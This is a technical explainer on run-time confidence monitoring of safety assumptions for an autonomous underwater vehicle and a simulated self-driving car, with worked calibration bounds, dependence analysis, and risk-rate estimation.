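A₁, A₂ and A₄ always matter. While the detector reports an obstacle, A₅ is irrelevant, because the detector has not missed it. While it reports nothing, A₆ is irrelevant, and so is A₃, because the controller does not use the distance to an obstacle. A false report matters because the vehicle may steer to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and lose the pipeline.

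Write D for "the detector currently reports an obstacle". The analysis then gives

(¬D ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₄ ∧ A₅) ∨ (D ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄ ∧ A₆)

The position paper prints this formula with A₅ and A₆ swapped, which contradicts the explanation just above the printed version. The paper's definition of A₆ confirms that the swap is a mistake. A₆ is the assumption that *if* the detector reports an obstacle, the true distance to one is below some limit. When it reports none, A₆ is automatically true, so requiring A₆ in that case adds nothing.

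Some invented confidences show how much the formula matters. Let them be 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.99 for A₁ to A₆, and treat the assumptions as independent. The combined confidence is then

- No obstacle reported: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.72
- Obstacle reported: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.80
- All six always required: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.64

A vehicle that aborts its mission when confidence falls below 0.7 would continue in both modes under the formula, but would abort in both if the engineers had joined all six assumptions with "and". The printed formula would give 0.65 when an obstacle is reported and 0.89 when none is. The second value is far too high, because the main danger in that mode is a rock that the detector has missed.

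Treating the assumptions as independent is only a convenience here. A₃, A₅ and A₆ all concern the same detector, and one murky image can violate all three, so Ruchkin and colleagues recommend a joint probabilistic model for assumptions about the same component.

Splitting the assumptions by mode can also hide a real danger. Suppose the detector reports a distant rock but misses a closer one. The formula then ignores A₅, but A₃ fails because the detector is supposed to give the distance to the *nearest* obstacle and the reported distance is wrong. The monitor for A₃ therefore has to cover this case.

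The modes can also change quickly. A vehicle with nothing ahead may meet an obstacle ten seconds later, and then A₃ and A₆ matter. The formula describes only the present moment, so it does not cover a collision that might happen later. The position paper leaves open how confidence relates to the time horizon.

### Following the vehicle with particles

The experiment in the confidence-composition paper is much narrower than the analysis. Its scenario has no obstacles, so A₃, A₅ and A₆ are not needed. It keeps a state assumption and a dynamics assumption, and the dynamics assumption also includes a simple model of the measurements.

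A detailed simulator stands in for the real vehicle. Ruchkin and colleagues did not know the exact equations of this "real" system, unlike those of the mountain car, and the proof uses a simpler linear model fitted to the vehicle's behaviour. The controller issues a command every two seconds. At any given moment, the vehicle counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, the range of its side sonar, for the next 30 seconds.

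Each run starts with the vehicle 12 to 22 metres from the pipe and heading towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees. The vehicle must turn sharply left before it comes within 10 metres of the pipe. Without a turn, a vehicle that starts 12 metres away at 25 degrees crosses that limit after travelling 4.7 metres, while one that starts 22 metres away at 5 degrees travels 138 metres first. Some starts lie outside the region where verification succeeded and so violate A₁. Each run also has a 33% chance that a fin gets stuck and limits how fast the vehicle can turn, which violates A₂.

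A₁ now concerns the vehicle's current distance and heading, whereas for the mountain car it concerned the start of the run, so it can now be true at one moment and false a few seconds later. The first monitor, M₁, tracks A₁ with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses, called particles, of the vehicle's distance and heading.

At each step, the filter uses the dynamics model to move every particle according to the latest command. It then reweights the particles by how well they predict the sonar's measurements, as the mountain car's start monitor did with its samples. A typical filter also occasionally replaces the lowest-weight particles with copies of the highest-weight ones, to avoid spending computation on very unlikely states. As before, M₁ is the share of the weight inside the verified region.

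Suppose a particle is 14 metres from the pipe, heading 20 degrees towards it at an assumed speed of 1 metre per second. If the vehicle travels straight for two seconds, the particle ends up 13.3 metres from the pipe. The side sonar points at right angles to the vehicle's heading, so it should measure 13.3 / cos 20° = 14.2 metres. A reading near 14.2 increases the particle's weight, and a reading of 17 reduces it. If the edge of the verified region lies between 14 and 13.3 metres at that heading, the particle has also left the region, and M₁ falls even though the sonar reading matches the model's prediction exactly.

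The model computes the measured heading by adding d times the commanded turn to the true heading, with d between −0.1 and 1.5, because the vehicle's estimate of its heading lags behind during turns. With d = 1.5, a commanded turn of 10 degrees makes the measured heading wrong by 15 degrees. Ruchkin and colleagues included d to make the model more safety-relevant, since many safe turns would otherwise have counted as violations.

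Against A₁, M₁ has an AUC of 0.829, well below the 0.987 of its counterpart on the mountain car, where the first reading determined the starting position exactly. The underwater vehicle's filter also depends on the assumption that the other monitor checks. It moves its particles with the dynamics model, so when a fin sticks, the particles turn faster than the vehicle does until new readings correct them.

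The second monitor, M₂, applies ModelGuard's consistency test to the last four observations. It is weak again, with an AUC of 0.676 against A₂.

### What the second monitor added

The data consist of 3,880 samples from 194 runs, with one prediction per second for the first 20 seconds of each run. The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into tuning and test halves. The ± figures are standard deviations across the splits.

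| Confidence | ECE | CCE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ alone | 0.111 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.12 | 0.202 | 0.796 ± 0.01 |
| M₂ alone | 0.239 ± 0.06 | 0.317 ± 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.659 ± 0.02 |
| Product | 0.107 ± 0.03 | 0.184 ± 0.12 | 0.182 | 0.821 ± 0.009 |
| Power product | 0.239 ± 0.07 | −0.044 ± 0.08 | 0.235 | 0.821 ± 0.009 |
| Weighted average | 0.188 ± 0.06 | 0.417 ± 0.10 | 0.227 | 0.807 ± 0.009 |
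| Logistic regression | 0.079 ± 0.03 | 0.143 ± 0.08 | 0.173 | 0.829 ± 0.009 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.140 ± 0.02 | 0.220 ± 0.09 | 0.153 | 0.917 ± 0.02 |

Multiplying M₁ by M₂ improved the results only slightly. The ECE fell by 0.004, which is a tenth of its standard deviation and so no evidence of better calibration. The AUC rose by 0.025, which means that out of 1,000 pairs of one safe and one unsafe moment, the product ranks about 821 correctly, compared with about 796 for M₁ alone. The CCE fell from 0.316 to 0.184. This would matter more if it held up, because it means less overconfidence at the worst level, but the fall is only about one standard deviation.

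For the mountain car, by contrast, the product's ECE was less than half that of M₁ alone, and its AUC was 0.085 higher. The results probably differ because A₁ refers to different points in the run. The car's M₁ concerned only the start, so it could not reflect a steep hill. The underwater vehicle's M₁ follows the current state, so when a fin sticks and the vehicle soon drifts out of the verified region, M₁ falls regardless of M₂.

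The results also rest on 3,880 observations from only 194 independent runs, and samples from the same run may have ended up in both halves of the data. For the mountain car, the spread of M₁'s AUC suggested that the researchers kept each run whole when they split the data. Here the same formula suggests that they split individual samples, because it predicts a spread of about 0.03 for whole runs and about 0.007 for single samples, and the published figure is 0.01. The formula is rough, because the moments within a run differ from one another. But if runs were divided between the halves, all the scores are somewhat too high. Sequential Bayes would benefit most, since its histograms can fit the details of particular runs, so its AUC of 0.917 needs confirmation on new runs.

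Extra caution worked better than it had for the mountain car. Weighting overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence (λ = 0.8) lowered the product's CCE from 0.184 to −0.080, so on average it no longer overstated safety at any level. However, its ECE almost tripled, to 0.310. The power product with ordinary calibration was also conservative and had a lower ECE.

### Why only 6% of violations were harmless

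The vehicle stayed safe in 6% of the traces that violated the assumptions, compared with 18% for the mountain car, so the vehicle's assumptions are more relevant to safety. As a result, the product predicts the vehicle's safety about as well as it predicts whether the assumptions hold, with an ECE of 0.107 for safety and 0.109 for the assumptions, and an AUC of 0.821 and 0.820. For the mountain car, the AUC dropped from 0.887 for the assumptions to 0.784 for safety. The remaining errors for the vehicle come mostly from the monitors, so improving them would help more than improving the assumptions.

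Harmless violations have two sources, which Ruchkin and colleagues separate in a theorem. The real vehicle may behave safely in a way that the model cannot represent, or the assumption may exclude behaviour that is safe within the model. If the chance of safety is at most e₁ in the first situation and at most e₂ in the second, then

P(safe | assumptions violated) ≤ e₁ + e₂

Engineers can reduce e₁ by widening the model, as they did with the heading lag d, and e₂ by verifying more of the safe starting states, but both make the proof harder.

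The 6% also depends on the scenario. Every run began with the vehicle heading for the pipe and needing to turn sharply, which is when a stuck fin does the most harm. On a straight stretch 30 metres from the pipe, the same fault might be harmless for minutes, and the share of harmless violations would be higher.

The experiment also did not test the assumption that motivated the work. The runs varied the starting position, the heading and the fin, but not the clarity of the water or the quality of the sonar images. The position paper had proposed monitoring the perception network through its calibrated confidence. The experiment shows that monitors can track a vehicle's state and, less well, its dynamics, but not whether they can detect when a network misreads an image.

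### Assumptions that nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can monitor an unlisted assumption. Assumption effect analysis does not solve this, because it starts from a list of assumptions. If the engineers had forgotten A₅ in the example above, the confidence with no obstacle reported would have been 0.90 instead of 0.72.

Ruchkin and colleagues give a partial answer when they argue that their method, unlike many others, needs no complete list of hazards and failure modes. This is true of the dynamics assumption. A stuck fin, a strong current and a tangled rope all make the vehicle move differently from the model, so one monitor can detect all three even if no one anticipated them. The verifier also helps engineers notice when they have left out a restriction that the proof needs within the model, because the proof then fails.

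Neither safeguard covers a fact that the model omits and that does not disturb the vehicle's motion. For example, a rock that the sonar misses changes neither the motion nor the readings until the vehicle hits it. The method also assumes that the real vehicle runs the same controller as the model. If an engineer retrains the network after the proof, the proof no longer applies, even though every assumption on the list may still hold.

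A checklist can reduce omissions, and the 14 labels that Li and colleagues used to sort the assumptions in their survey can serve as one. The underwater vehicle's six assumptions fit the labels for starting states, model validity and perception. None concerns timing (such as a command that arrives late), faults or tampering. Ruchkin and colleagues present the six as only a subset, so gaps are expected, but the labels make them easy to spot.

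The survey also includes a sensing assumption that engineers could monitor directly. Yang and Ozay's 2021 controller is guaranteed to be safe only if at most k of every m consecutive measurements are missing, which a program can check by counting. Li and colleagues urge researchers to state such conditions routinely, including limits on noise and delay and minimum detection rates for dangerous objects. They admit that page limits and writing habits may explain some of the omissions they found, so the engineers behind a system may know more than they wrote in their paper.

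Several proposals from 2026 would use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, for part of this work. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest that such models could read requirements and verification results, draft monitoring rules and point out missing assumptions. They insist that the output is only a proposal, and that engineers would have to check each rule for consistency, trace it to a requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour, since a well-formed rule can still misstate its source or omit an exception. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment on how many missing assumptions a model finds.

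Existing prototypes mostly translate rules that people have already written. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into run-time monitors for robots. Each monitor has a check, a severity level, a response and a scope that determines when it is active. The formula for the underwater vehicle limits scope in a similar way, activating A₅ only while the detector reports nothing. *SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, 2026) uses a language model to turn a user's request into specifications that a program can check before a device acts. The paper shows safety constraints being checked in one worked example but does not measure how well this works.

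*HiddenLens* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of the missing item. It finds ambiguous terms in a software requirement and prompts a language model to state the assumption behind each one, the risk if that assumption is wrong, and a question for the analyst. For the requirement "keep a safe distance from obstacles", such a tool might generate the question "Does a drifting net count as an obstacle?" But it works from the words in the requirement, and a requirement that never mentions the controller's software contains no ambiguous term about retraining for it to find.

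The checks that Zheng and colleagues call for have a similar gap. They can expose a bad rule, but if a model overlooks an assumption, there is no rule to check. Generated monitors can also introduce new assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models and found at least two unstated assumptions in every task, with an average of 3.8. These assumptions, about things like data formats and error handling, could be found only by inspecting the code. If a language model writes the program that monitors A₅, engineers will have to inspect that program for assumptions as well.

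## How wrong a combined confidence can be

A combined confidence can be wrong even when the list of assumptions is complete. Each monitor has its own calibration error, and multiplying the confidences adds more error if the assumptions tend to fail together or tend to fail at different times. Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the total error for two assumptions that must both hold. The mountain car and the underwater vehicle each have two such assumptions, so the bounds can be checked against their measured errors.

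### The conditions behind the theorems

Let C be the combined confidence, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the maximum calibration errors (MCE) of M₁ and M₂. The theorems rely on three conditions:

- Given C, the assumptions A₁ and A₂ are independent.
- Given M₁, the value of C adds no information about A₁, and likewise for M₂ and A₂.
- Fixing C does not increase the variance of M₁ or M₂.

The second condition carries each monitor's calibration over to the combined confidence. Take all the moments when C is 0.45, and suppose that M₁ averages 0.7 over them. A₁ then holds in 70% of those moments, give or take ε₁. In symbols,

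E[M₁ | C] − ε₁ ≤ P(A₁ | C) ≤ E[M₁ | C] + ε₁

where E[M₁ | C] is the average of M₁ over the moments with that value of C. The proofs for the product and the weighted average both start from this lemma.

### The average error of a product

By the first condition, the probability that both assumptions hold given C is P(A₁ | C) × P(A₂ | C). The lemma replaces each factor with the monitor's average output, at a cost of at most ε₁ and ε₂. The product of the two averages still differs from C, which is the product of the outputs themselves. This difference is the covariance of M₁ and M₂ given C, and the third condition limits it to √(V₁V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the monitors' variances. The bound on the expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore

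ECE(M₁M₂) ≤ max[4ε₁ε₂, √(V₁V₂) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂]

The first term covers the case where both averages are smaller than the errors. If the two errors are equal, the first term can be larger than the second only if the errors exceed two-thirds, so in practice the second term sets the bound.

For two good monitors, each with an MCE of 0.05 and a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.1425, so the combined confidence is off by at most 14.25 percentage points on average.

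The bound is much higher for real monitors. The mountain car's monitors had MCEs of 0.157 and 0.322, which give a bound of 0.53 even before the variance term is added. The measured ECE of the product against the two assumptions was 0.087. The underwater vehicle's monitors had MCEs of 0.41 and 0.317, which give a bound above 0.86, and the measured ECE was 0.109.

The weighted average has a worse bound:

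ECE(w₁M₁ + w₂M₂) ≤ max[ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂, max(w₁, w₂) + ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂]

The bound for averaging is at least as large as the larger weight, so it is at least 0.5 even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated. It has to cover the case where one confidence is 1 and the other is 0, when the average equals one of the weights. For the car, the bound is at least 0.93, while the measured error is 0.349. The theorem correctly predicts that averaging is the worse choice, but the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of the error.

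### The overconfidence of a product

For safety, the more important quantity is the conservative calibration error (CCE), which measures overconfidence. If M₁M₂ = x, neither monitor can be below x, because neither can exceed 1. With the lemma and the first condition, this gives

P(A₁ ∧ A₂ | C = x) ≥ max(0, x − ε₁) × max(0, x − ε₂)

The CCE is at most the largest gap between x and the right-hand side. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, that gap is x − x², which peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on low values of the product to be conservative, and therefore propose the power product.

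The 0.25 arises only because the proof replaces both monitors' outputs with x at once. When the product is 0.5, the outputs cannot both be 0.5, because if one is 0.5, the other must be 1. Under the paper's own conditions, two perfectly calibrated monitors never make the product overconfident, since the average of M₁ times the average of M₂, over moments when M₁M₂ = x, is never less than x (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).

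### A tighter version

The paper's first condition can also fail when the product is exactly right. Suppose two perfectly calibrated monitors output 0.9 and 0.5 half the time, and 0.5 and 0.9 the other half, so their product C is always 0.45. If the assumptions are independent once both outputs are fixed, both hold with probability 0.45, which equals C. But each assumption holds in 70% of these moments, so the condition would require a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The gap of 0.04 is the variance term in the good-monitor example above. It arises because the condition fixes only the product, not which monitor gave the low output.

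A more natural condition is that, given both outputs, the assumptions are independent and each depends only on its own monitor. Write q₁ and q₂ for the true frequencies behind the outputs M₁ and M₂. Then

q₁q₂ − M₁M₂ = (q₁ − M₁)q₂ + M₁(q₂ − M₂)

Since q₂ and M₁ are at most 1, the error of the product is never more than the sum of the two monitors' errors. Averaging over all moments gives

ECE(M₁M₂) ≤ ECE₁ + ECE₂

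For overconfidence, the worst case is that both monitors output 1 and each overstates its assumption by its full CCE, so

CCE(M₁M₂) ≤ CCE₁ + CCE₂ − CCE₁ × CCE₂

Negative CCEs count as zero here. The table compares these limits with the published ones and with the errors that Ruchkin and colleagues measured against the two assumptions.

| Error of the product | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
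| ECE, published bound | above 0.53 | above 0.86 |
| ECE, sum of the monitors' ECEs | 0.178 | 0.297 |
| ECE, measured | 0.087 | 0.109 |
| CCE, published bound | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CCE, from the monitors' CCEs | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| CCE, measured | 0.207 | 0.196 |

Most of the improvement in the ECE comes from using average errors. The published bound applies the worst bin's error to every moment. For the car's M₁, that error (the MCE) is 0.157, while the average error (the ECE) is 0.021.

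The published theorems cover only two monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues call the extension to three or more mathematically challenging, but it is easy under the alternative condition, where the ECEs add up and the CCE of n monitors is at most 1 − (1 − CCE₁) × … × (1 − CCEₙ). Five monitors that each overstate their confidence by at most 0.05 could together overstate it by 0.23. The underwater vehicle needs five assumptions to hold while its detector reports an obstacle. With five such monitors, a combined reading of 0.9 would guarantee only a 0.67 probability that the assumptions hold, even though these monitors would be far better than those in the experiments.

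Both sets of conditions are open to doubt. Ruchkin and colleagues say that the assumptions were approximately independent in their case studies and that the variance condition always held, but they publish no figures for either and leave a proper test to future work. The remaining condition, that the other monitor adds no information about A₁, looks doubtful for the underwater vehicle. When a fin sticks, M₁ is inaccurate for a while, and a low M₂ at that moment is evidence against A₁ that M₁ does not reflect. The measured errors fall within all the bounds, but the bounds are so loose that this is only weak evidence that the conditions hold.

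### From the assumptions to safety

The vehicle's operators care about safety, and the assumptions are only a means of estimating it. Two further theorems make the connection.

Suppose the combined confidence has an ECE of at most e₃ against the assumptions. Let e₁ and e₂ be the limits on the two sources of harmless violations, the model and the assumptions. Then

ECE against safety ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

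The proof builds on the earlier lower-bound argument, in which the system is safe at least as often as the assumptions hold. Averaged over all moments, the two frequencies differ by P(safe | violated) × P(violated), which is at most e₁ + e₂.

The experiments don't measure e₁ and e₂ separately, but the share of violations that stayed safe can stand in for their sum. Adding e₃ to that share gives the car a limit of 0.18 + 0.087 = 0.27, compared with a measured ECE against safety of 0.129. The underwater vehicle's limit is 0.06 + 0.109 = 0.17, compared with a measured 0.107. These limits are within about a factor of two of the measured values, much closer than the limits for the product, but they rely on a measured e₃. An engineer who has only the separate monitors' MCEs would have to use 0.53 or more for the car's e₃, which would raise the limit above 0.71.

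The car's limit is also higher than it needs to be, because the last step of the proof drops the factor P(violated). The hill was too steep in half of the runs, so this factor is between about 0.5 and 1, and including it gives a limit between 0.18 and 0.27.

The bound on overconfidence needs no such allowance. By the same lower-bound argument, if the CCE against the assumptions is at most e, the CCE against safety is also at most e. The published results are consistent with this: in all 18 pairs of average CCEs for combined monitors, across both systems and both calibration settings, the CCE against safety is lower. But the assumptions must be sufficient for safety. The car's M₁ on its own had a CCE of 0.152 against A₁ but 0.456 against safety, because A₁ does not cover the steepness of the hill.

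### When assumptions fail together

Consider two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures always coincide, both assumptions hold with probability 0.9, and if they never coincide, with probability 0.8. Independence gives 0.81, close to the bottom of the range. For any two probabilities p₁ and p₂,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These are the Fréchet bounds, and nobody can improve on them without knowing something about how the assumptions depend on each other.

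A shared cause moves the probability that both assumptions hold towards the upper end of its range. Suppose the water is murky 10% of the time, and each assumption holds with probability 0.98 in clear water and 0.18 in murky water. Each then holds with probability 0.9 overall. If they are independent within each kind of water, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.868.

| | Failures never coincide | Independent | Murky-water example | Failures always coincide |
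|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.868 | 0.90 |
| At least one holds | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.932 | 0.90 |

When safety needs both assumptions to hold, multiplying their confidences gives too low a figure in murky water, which errs on the safe side. When either of two redundant sensors would be enough, assuming independence gives a confidence of 0.99, but the true figure is 0.932. The chance that both sensors fail is then almost seven times as high as the engineers calculated.

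Multiplying the confidences in two assumptions, p₁ and p₂, overstates the probability that both hold if their failures coincide less often than they would if independent. For example, engineers might split a limit on sensor error into two assumptions, that the reading is not too long and that it is not too short. A reading can't be both too long and too short, so the failures never coincide. The product overstates the probability by at most (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is small when confidence is high. It is 0.01 for two assumptions at 0.9 and 0.25 for two at 0.5. Ruchkin and colleagues remark that independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. That is a fair warning about redundant assumptions joined by "or", but it is backwards for two assumptions that must both hold, which is the only case their theorems cover.

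At run time, the only dependence that matters is the part that the monitors' outputs don't already reflect. If murky water lowers both confidences, the outputs already include its effect. A shared cause that neither monitor detects can make the combined confidence wrong.

The strongest measurement of such a cause comes from a different field. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, proved the same asymmetry for chains of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out one stage of a task. They also measured the dependence in 18,000 automatically scored tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same language model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the dependence significantly, but choosing that model from a different vendor brought no significant further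 reduction. The 90% figure applies only to language models on those tasks, but two obstacle detectors trained on the same sonar images could share blind spots for much the same reason, and an engineer who counted them as independent backups would be too optimistic.

### Earlier work on detectors with known error rates

The same arithmetic applies to one detector over time. Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues studied this the year before CoCo in *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (2020). They wanted to predict how often a monitor would be wrong before it was built, using only the error rates of the detectors feeding it.

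In their underwater example, a detector reports each second that the pipeline is visible, that it is not visible, or that the answer is unknown. A monitor raises an alarm if the pipeline is out of view and does not reappear within d seconds. Let f be the probability that the detector reports a pipeline that isn't there, and u the probability that it answers "unknown" when there is none. The monitor's missed-alarm rate is

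1 − (1 − f)(1 − f − u)^d

When the vehicle has lost the pipeline, the alarm sounds only if the detector avoids a false sighting at the first moment and correctly reports "not visible" at each of the next d moments. With f = 0.1, u = 0 and d = 10, the missed-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 0.686. (The paper's discussion gives 0.651, which is the result for ten moments instead of eleven.) So even with a detector that is right 90% of the time, the monitor misses about two-thirds of real losses, which surprised the researchers. Reducing f to 0.01 lowers the rate to 0.105.

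A test on 73 simulated missions, 7.7 hours in all, compared predicting the monitor's error rate with the formula against running the finished monitor and counting its errors. For time limits from 2 to 30 seconds, the formula was typically off by 0.015 and counting by 0.013. With little data the formula was more accurate, because moments without a pipeline in view are more common than complete losses of the pipeline.

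The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent from one second to the next. The researchers broke this assumption by letting a run of wrong answers raise the chance of another from 0.1 to as much as 0.5. When this effect was strong, the formula put the missed-alarm rate more than 0.1 above the counted rate. The error is on the safe side, as the murky-water example would suggest. The alarm needs eleven correct answers in a row, and this is more likely than the formula predicts when correct answers come in runs.

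This method can't replace CoCo, because an error rate describes a monitor's record over many missions, while a confidence refers to the present moment. But it treats independence as something to check. The 2020 paper recommends asking experts about common causes and running statistical tests on the detector data, and suggests monitoring the independence assumptions themselves at run time.

### Combining confidences without independence

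Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, describes three ways to handle dependence in risk models generally: assume independence, choose a specific model of the dependence, or search every joint distribution that fits the separate probabilities and report the extremes. In his worked decision model, the analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave ranges that were too narrow.

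When all the assumptions must hold, the doubt in their combination (one minus the confidence) is at most the sum of the doubts in each assumption. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for building safety arguments, recommends using this sum when a step in the argument is not strictly deductive, and describes it as sound but often highly conservative.

When the monitors are confident, the worst case is only slightly lower than the product. The invented confidences for the underwater vehicle with an obstacle reported were 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The doubts add up to 0.21, so the worst case is 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the product. If two monitors are combined with max(0, M₁ + M₂ − 1), the result has a CCE of at most CCE₁ + CCE₂. This follows from the lemma and doesn't require the two assumptions to be independent. Ruchkin and colleagues did not include this function among their five,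 but it would be a natural addition, since it also needs no joint data.

The worst-case bound gives no guarantee when the monitors are mediocre. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the bound for n components is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/n or less. For four assumptions at 0.75 each, the bound is zero, whereas the product is 0.32.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models, cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners, some of whom doubted that a single number can reliably capture qualitative evidence. This objection applies less to run-time monitors, because engineers can compare each output with how often the assumption held.

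Ruchkin and colleagues suggest modelling dependence with copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into a joint one. Fitting a copula to data is a compromise between assuming independence and assuming the worst case, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show that it can overestimate the combined probability. In their example, each of three components works with probability 0.6 and each pair works together with probability 0.465. A standard Gaussian copula fits these figures and gives a probability of 0.392 that all three work. Another joint distribution has the same single and pair probabilities, but gives a probability of only 0.330 that all three work. If this second distribution is the true one, more data on single components and pairs narrows the error margin around 0.392 until the whole interval lies above the true value.

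Their remedy is to measure how often components work together and then take the lowest probability consistent with those measurements. In the example, the first component works 60% of the time, and it works together with the second 46.5% of the time and with the third equally often. Both shares fall within the same 60%, so all three must work together with a probability of at least 0.465 + 0.465 − 0.6 = 0.330. The single probabilities alone would give a worst case of zero. For more components, a linear program finds the minimum, with allowances for sampling error. On real data from a four-stage chain of agents, adding measurements of triples to those of singles and pairs raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41.

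For a vehicle, this would mean recording all the assumptions on the same runs, including runs in which several fail at once. Teams could no longer calibrate their monitors on separate datasets and multiply the results. The guarantee would also apply only to the mix of missions that was recorded.

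## A simulated self-driving car: risk that changes with conditions

CoCo starts from a formal proof, which is hard to obtain for a car that drives through a city by camera. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no proof. It estimates the expected number of accidents per minute under current conditions, rather than the probability that a set of assumptions holds. The estimate rises when a camera blurs or heavy rain interferes with the radar, and falls when conditions improve. The Vanderbilt University researchers tested the method mainly on a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

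### A road obstruction as a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram shows how an everyday event can turn into an accident. Threats on the left all lead to one central event, the top event, at which the system has lost control of the hazard. Consequences fan out on the right. Barriers stand on the lines between them, and each one can stop the chain. Hartsell and colleagues drew this bow-tie for obstructions in the road:

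| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Threat T1 | A pedestrian crosses the road |
| Threat T2 | Another vehicle is in the car's path |
| Barriers B1 and B2 | The learned driving controller slows down in time for the pedestrian (B1) or the vehicle (B2) |
| Top event | The car is approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed |
| Barrier B3 | Automatic emergency braking stops the car |
| Consequence | Collision |

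The controller steers by camera. The emergency brake uses radar and takes over when the distance to an object is shorter than the car's stopping distance.

ReSonAte allows only straight chains that meet at the top event, so it can't represent threats that make each other worse. Hartsell and colleagues consider such chains sufficient for many common hazards.

### From threats to collisions per minute

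Let s be the current state of the car and its surroundings, and R the rate of an event. For one threat with n barriers in its path,

R(accident | s) = R(threat | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × … × P(barrier n fails | s)

Suppose a car meets 0.5 threats a minute, its controller fails to slow down for 20% of them, and the emergency brake fails in 10% of those cases. The collision rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 a minute, or one every 100 minutes on average. If collisions happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt). For ten minutes, this is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

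The rates from different threats add up at the top event. If the car also meets 0.2 pedestrians a minute and fails to slow down for 30% of them, the total is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.016 collisions a minute. Engineers set a maximum acceptable rate for each level of severity, and the car can stop when the estimate exceeds it.

Before deployment the state is unknown, so engineers estimate the collision rate by averaging over the states they expect. The published equation averages the top-event rate and the emergency brake's failure probability separately, then multiplies the averages. This understates the risk if the same weather makes both worse. Suppose it rains half the time, with 0.2 top events a minute and a brake failure probability of 0.2 in rain, and that both figures are 0.02 in dry weather. The true average is 0.0202 collisions a minute, but the published equation gives 0.11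 × 0.11 = 0.0121. This error doesn't arise at run time if the state is known, because no averaging is needed.

### What makes a barrier fail

The state consists of the faults present, the environment, and the outputs of the run-time monitors. In the CARLA example, the emergency brake becomes less reliable as rain increases, and it fails completely if the radar fails. The controller's success depends on seven monitor outputs. Six are yes-or-no results from a blur detector and an occlusion detector for each of its three cameras, and the seventh is a continuous score from an out-of-distribution detector.

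The six yes-or-no detectors alone have 64 combinations of outputs. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes to study B2, fewer than five per combination, so they estimated the effect of each output separately. Every scene contained exactly one T2 threat and no pedestrians, while the weather and the faults varied. If n scenes had a certain fault and the top event occurred in k of them, then

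P(barrier succeeds | fault) = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With 29 top events in 50 scenes, this gives 0.42. With none, it gives 0.98 instead of 1, so that a small number of lucky scenes can't make the barrier look perfect. The controller handled pedestrians about as well as vehicles, so B1 uses the same estimates.

ReSonAte combines the effects by multiplying the separate success probabilities and dividing by the overall success probability P(b) once for every condition after the first. If P(b) is 0.4, and success falls to 0.3 with a blurred left camera and 0.2 with a blurred centre camera, the estimate for both faults is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.15. The formula assumes that the conditions are independent, both overall and among the cases where the barrier succeeds. It can also produce probabilities above 1, such as 1.225 for two conditions that each raise success from 0.4 to 0.7.

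The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve for the continuous score. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives one such curve, in which the factor for barrier success is 0.57 at a score of 0, 0.33 at 20 and 0.10 at 50. ReSonAte therefore relies less on the controller as the camera image becomes more unfamiliar.

### How a detector scores an unfamiliar image

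The score comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new input with examples set aside from the training data. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes the steps for a camera.

The detector first needs a nonconformity score, a number that is larger for less familiar images. One way to get this score is to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score.

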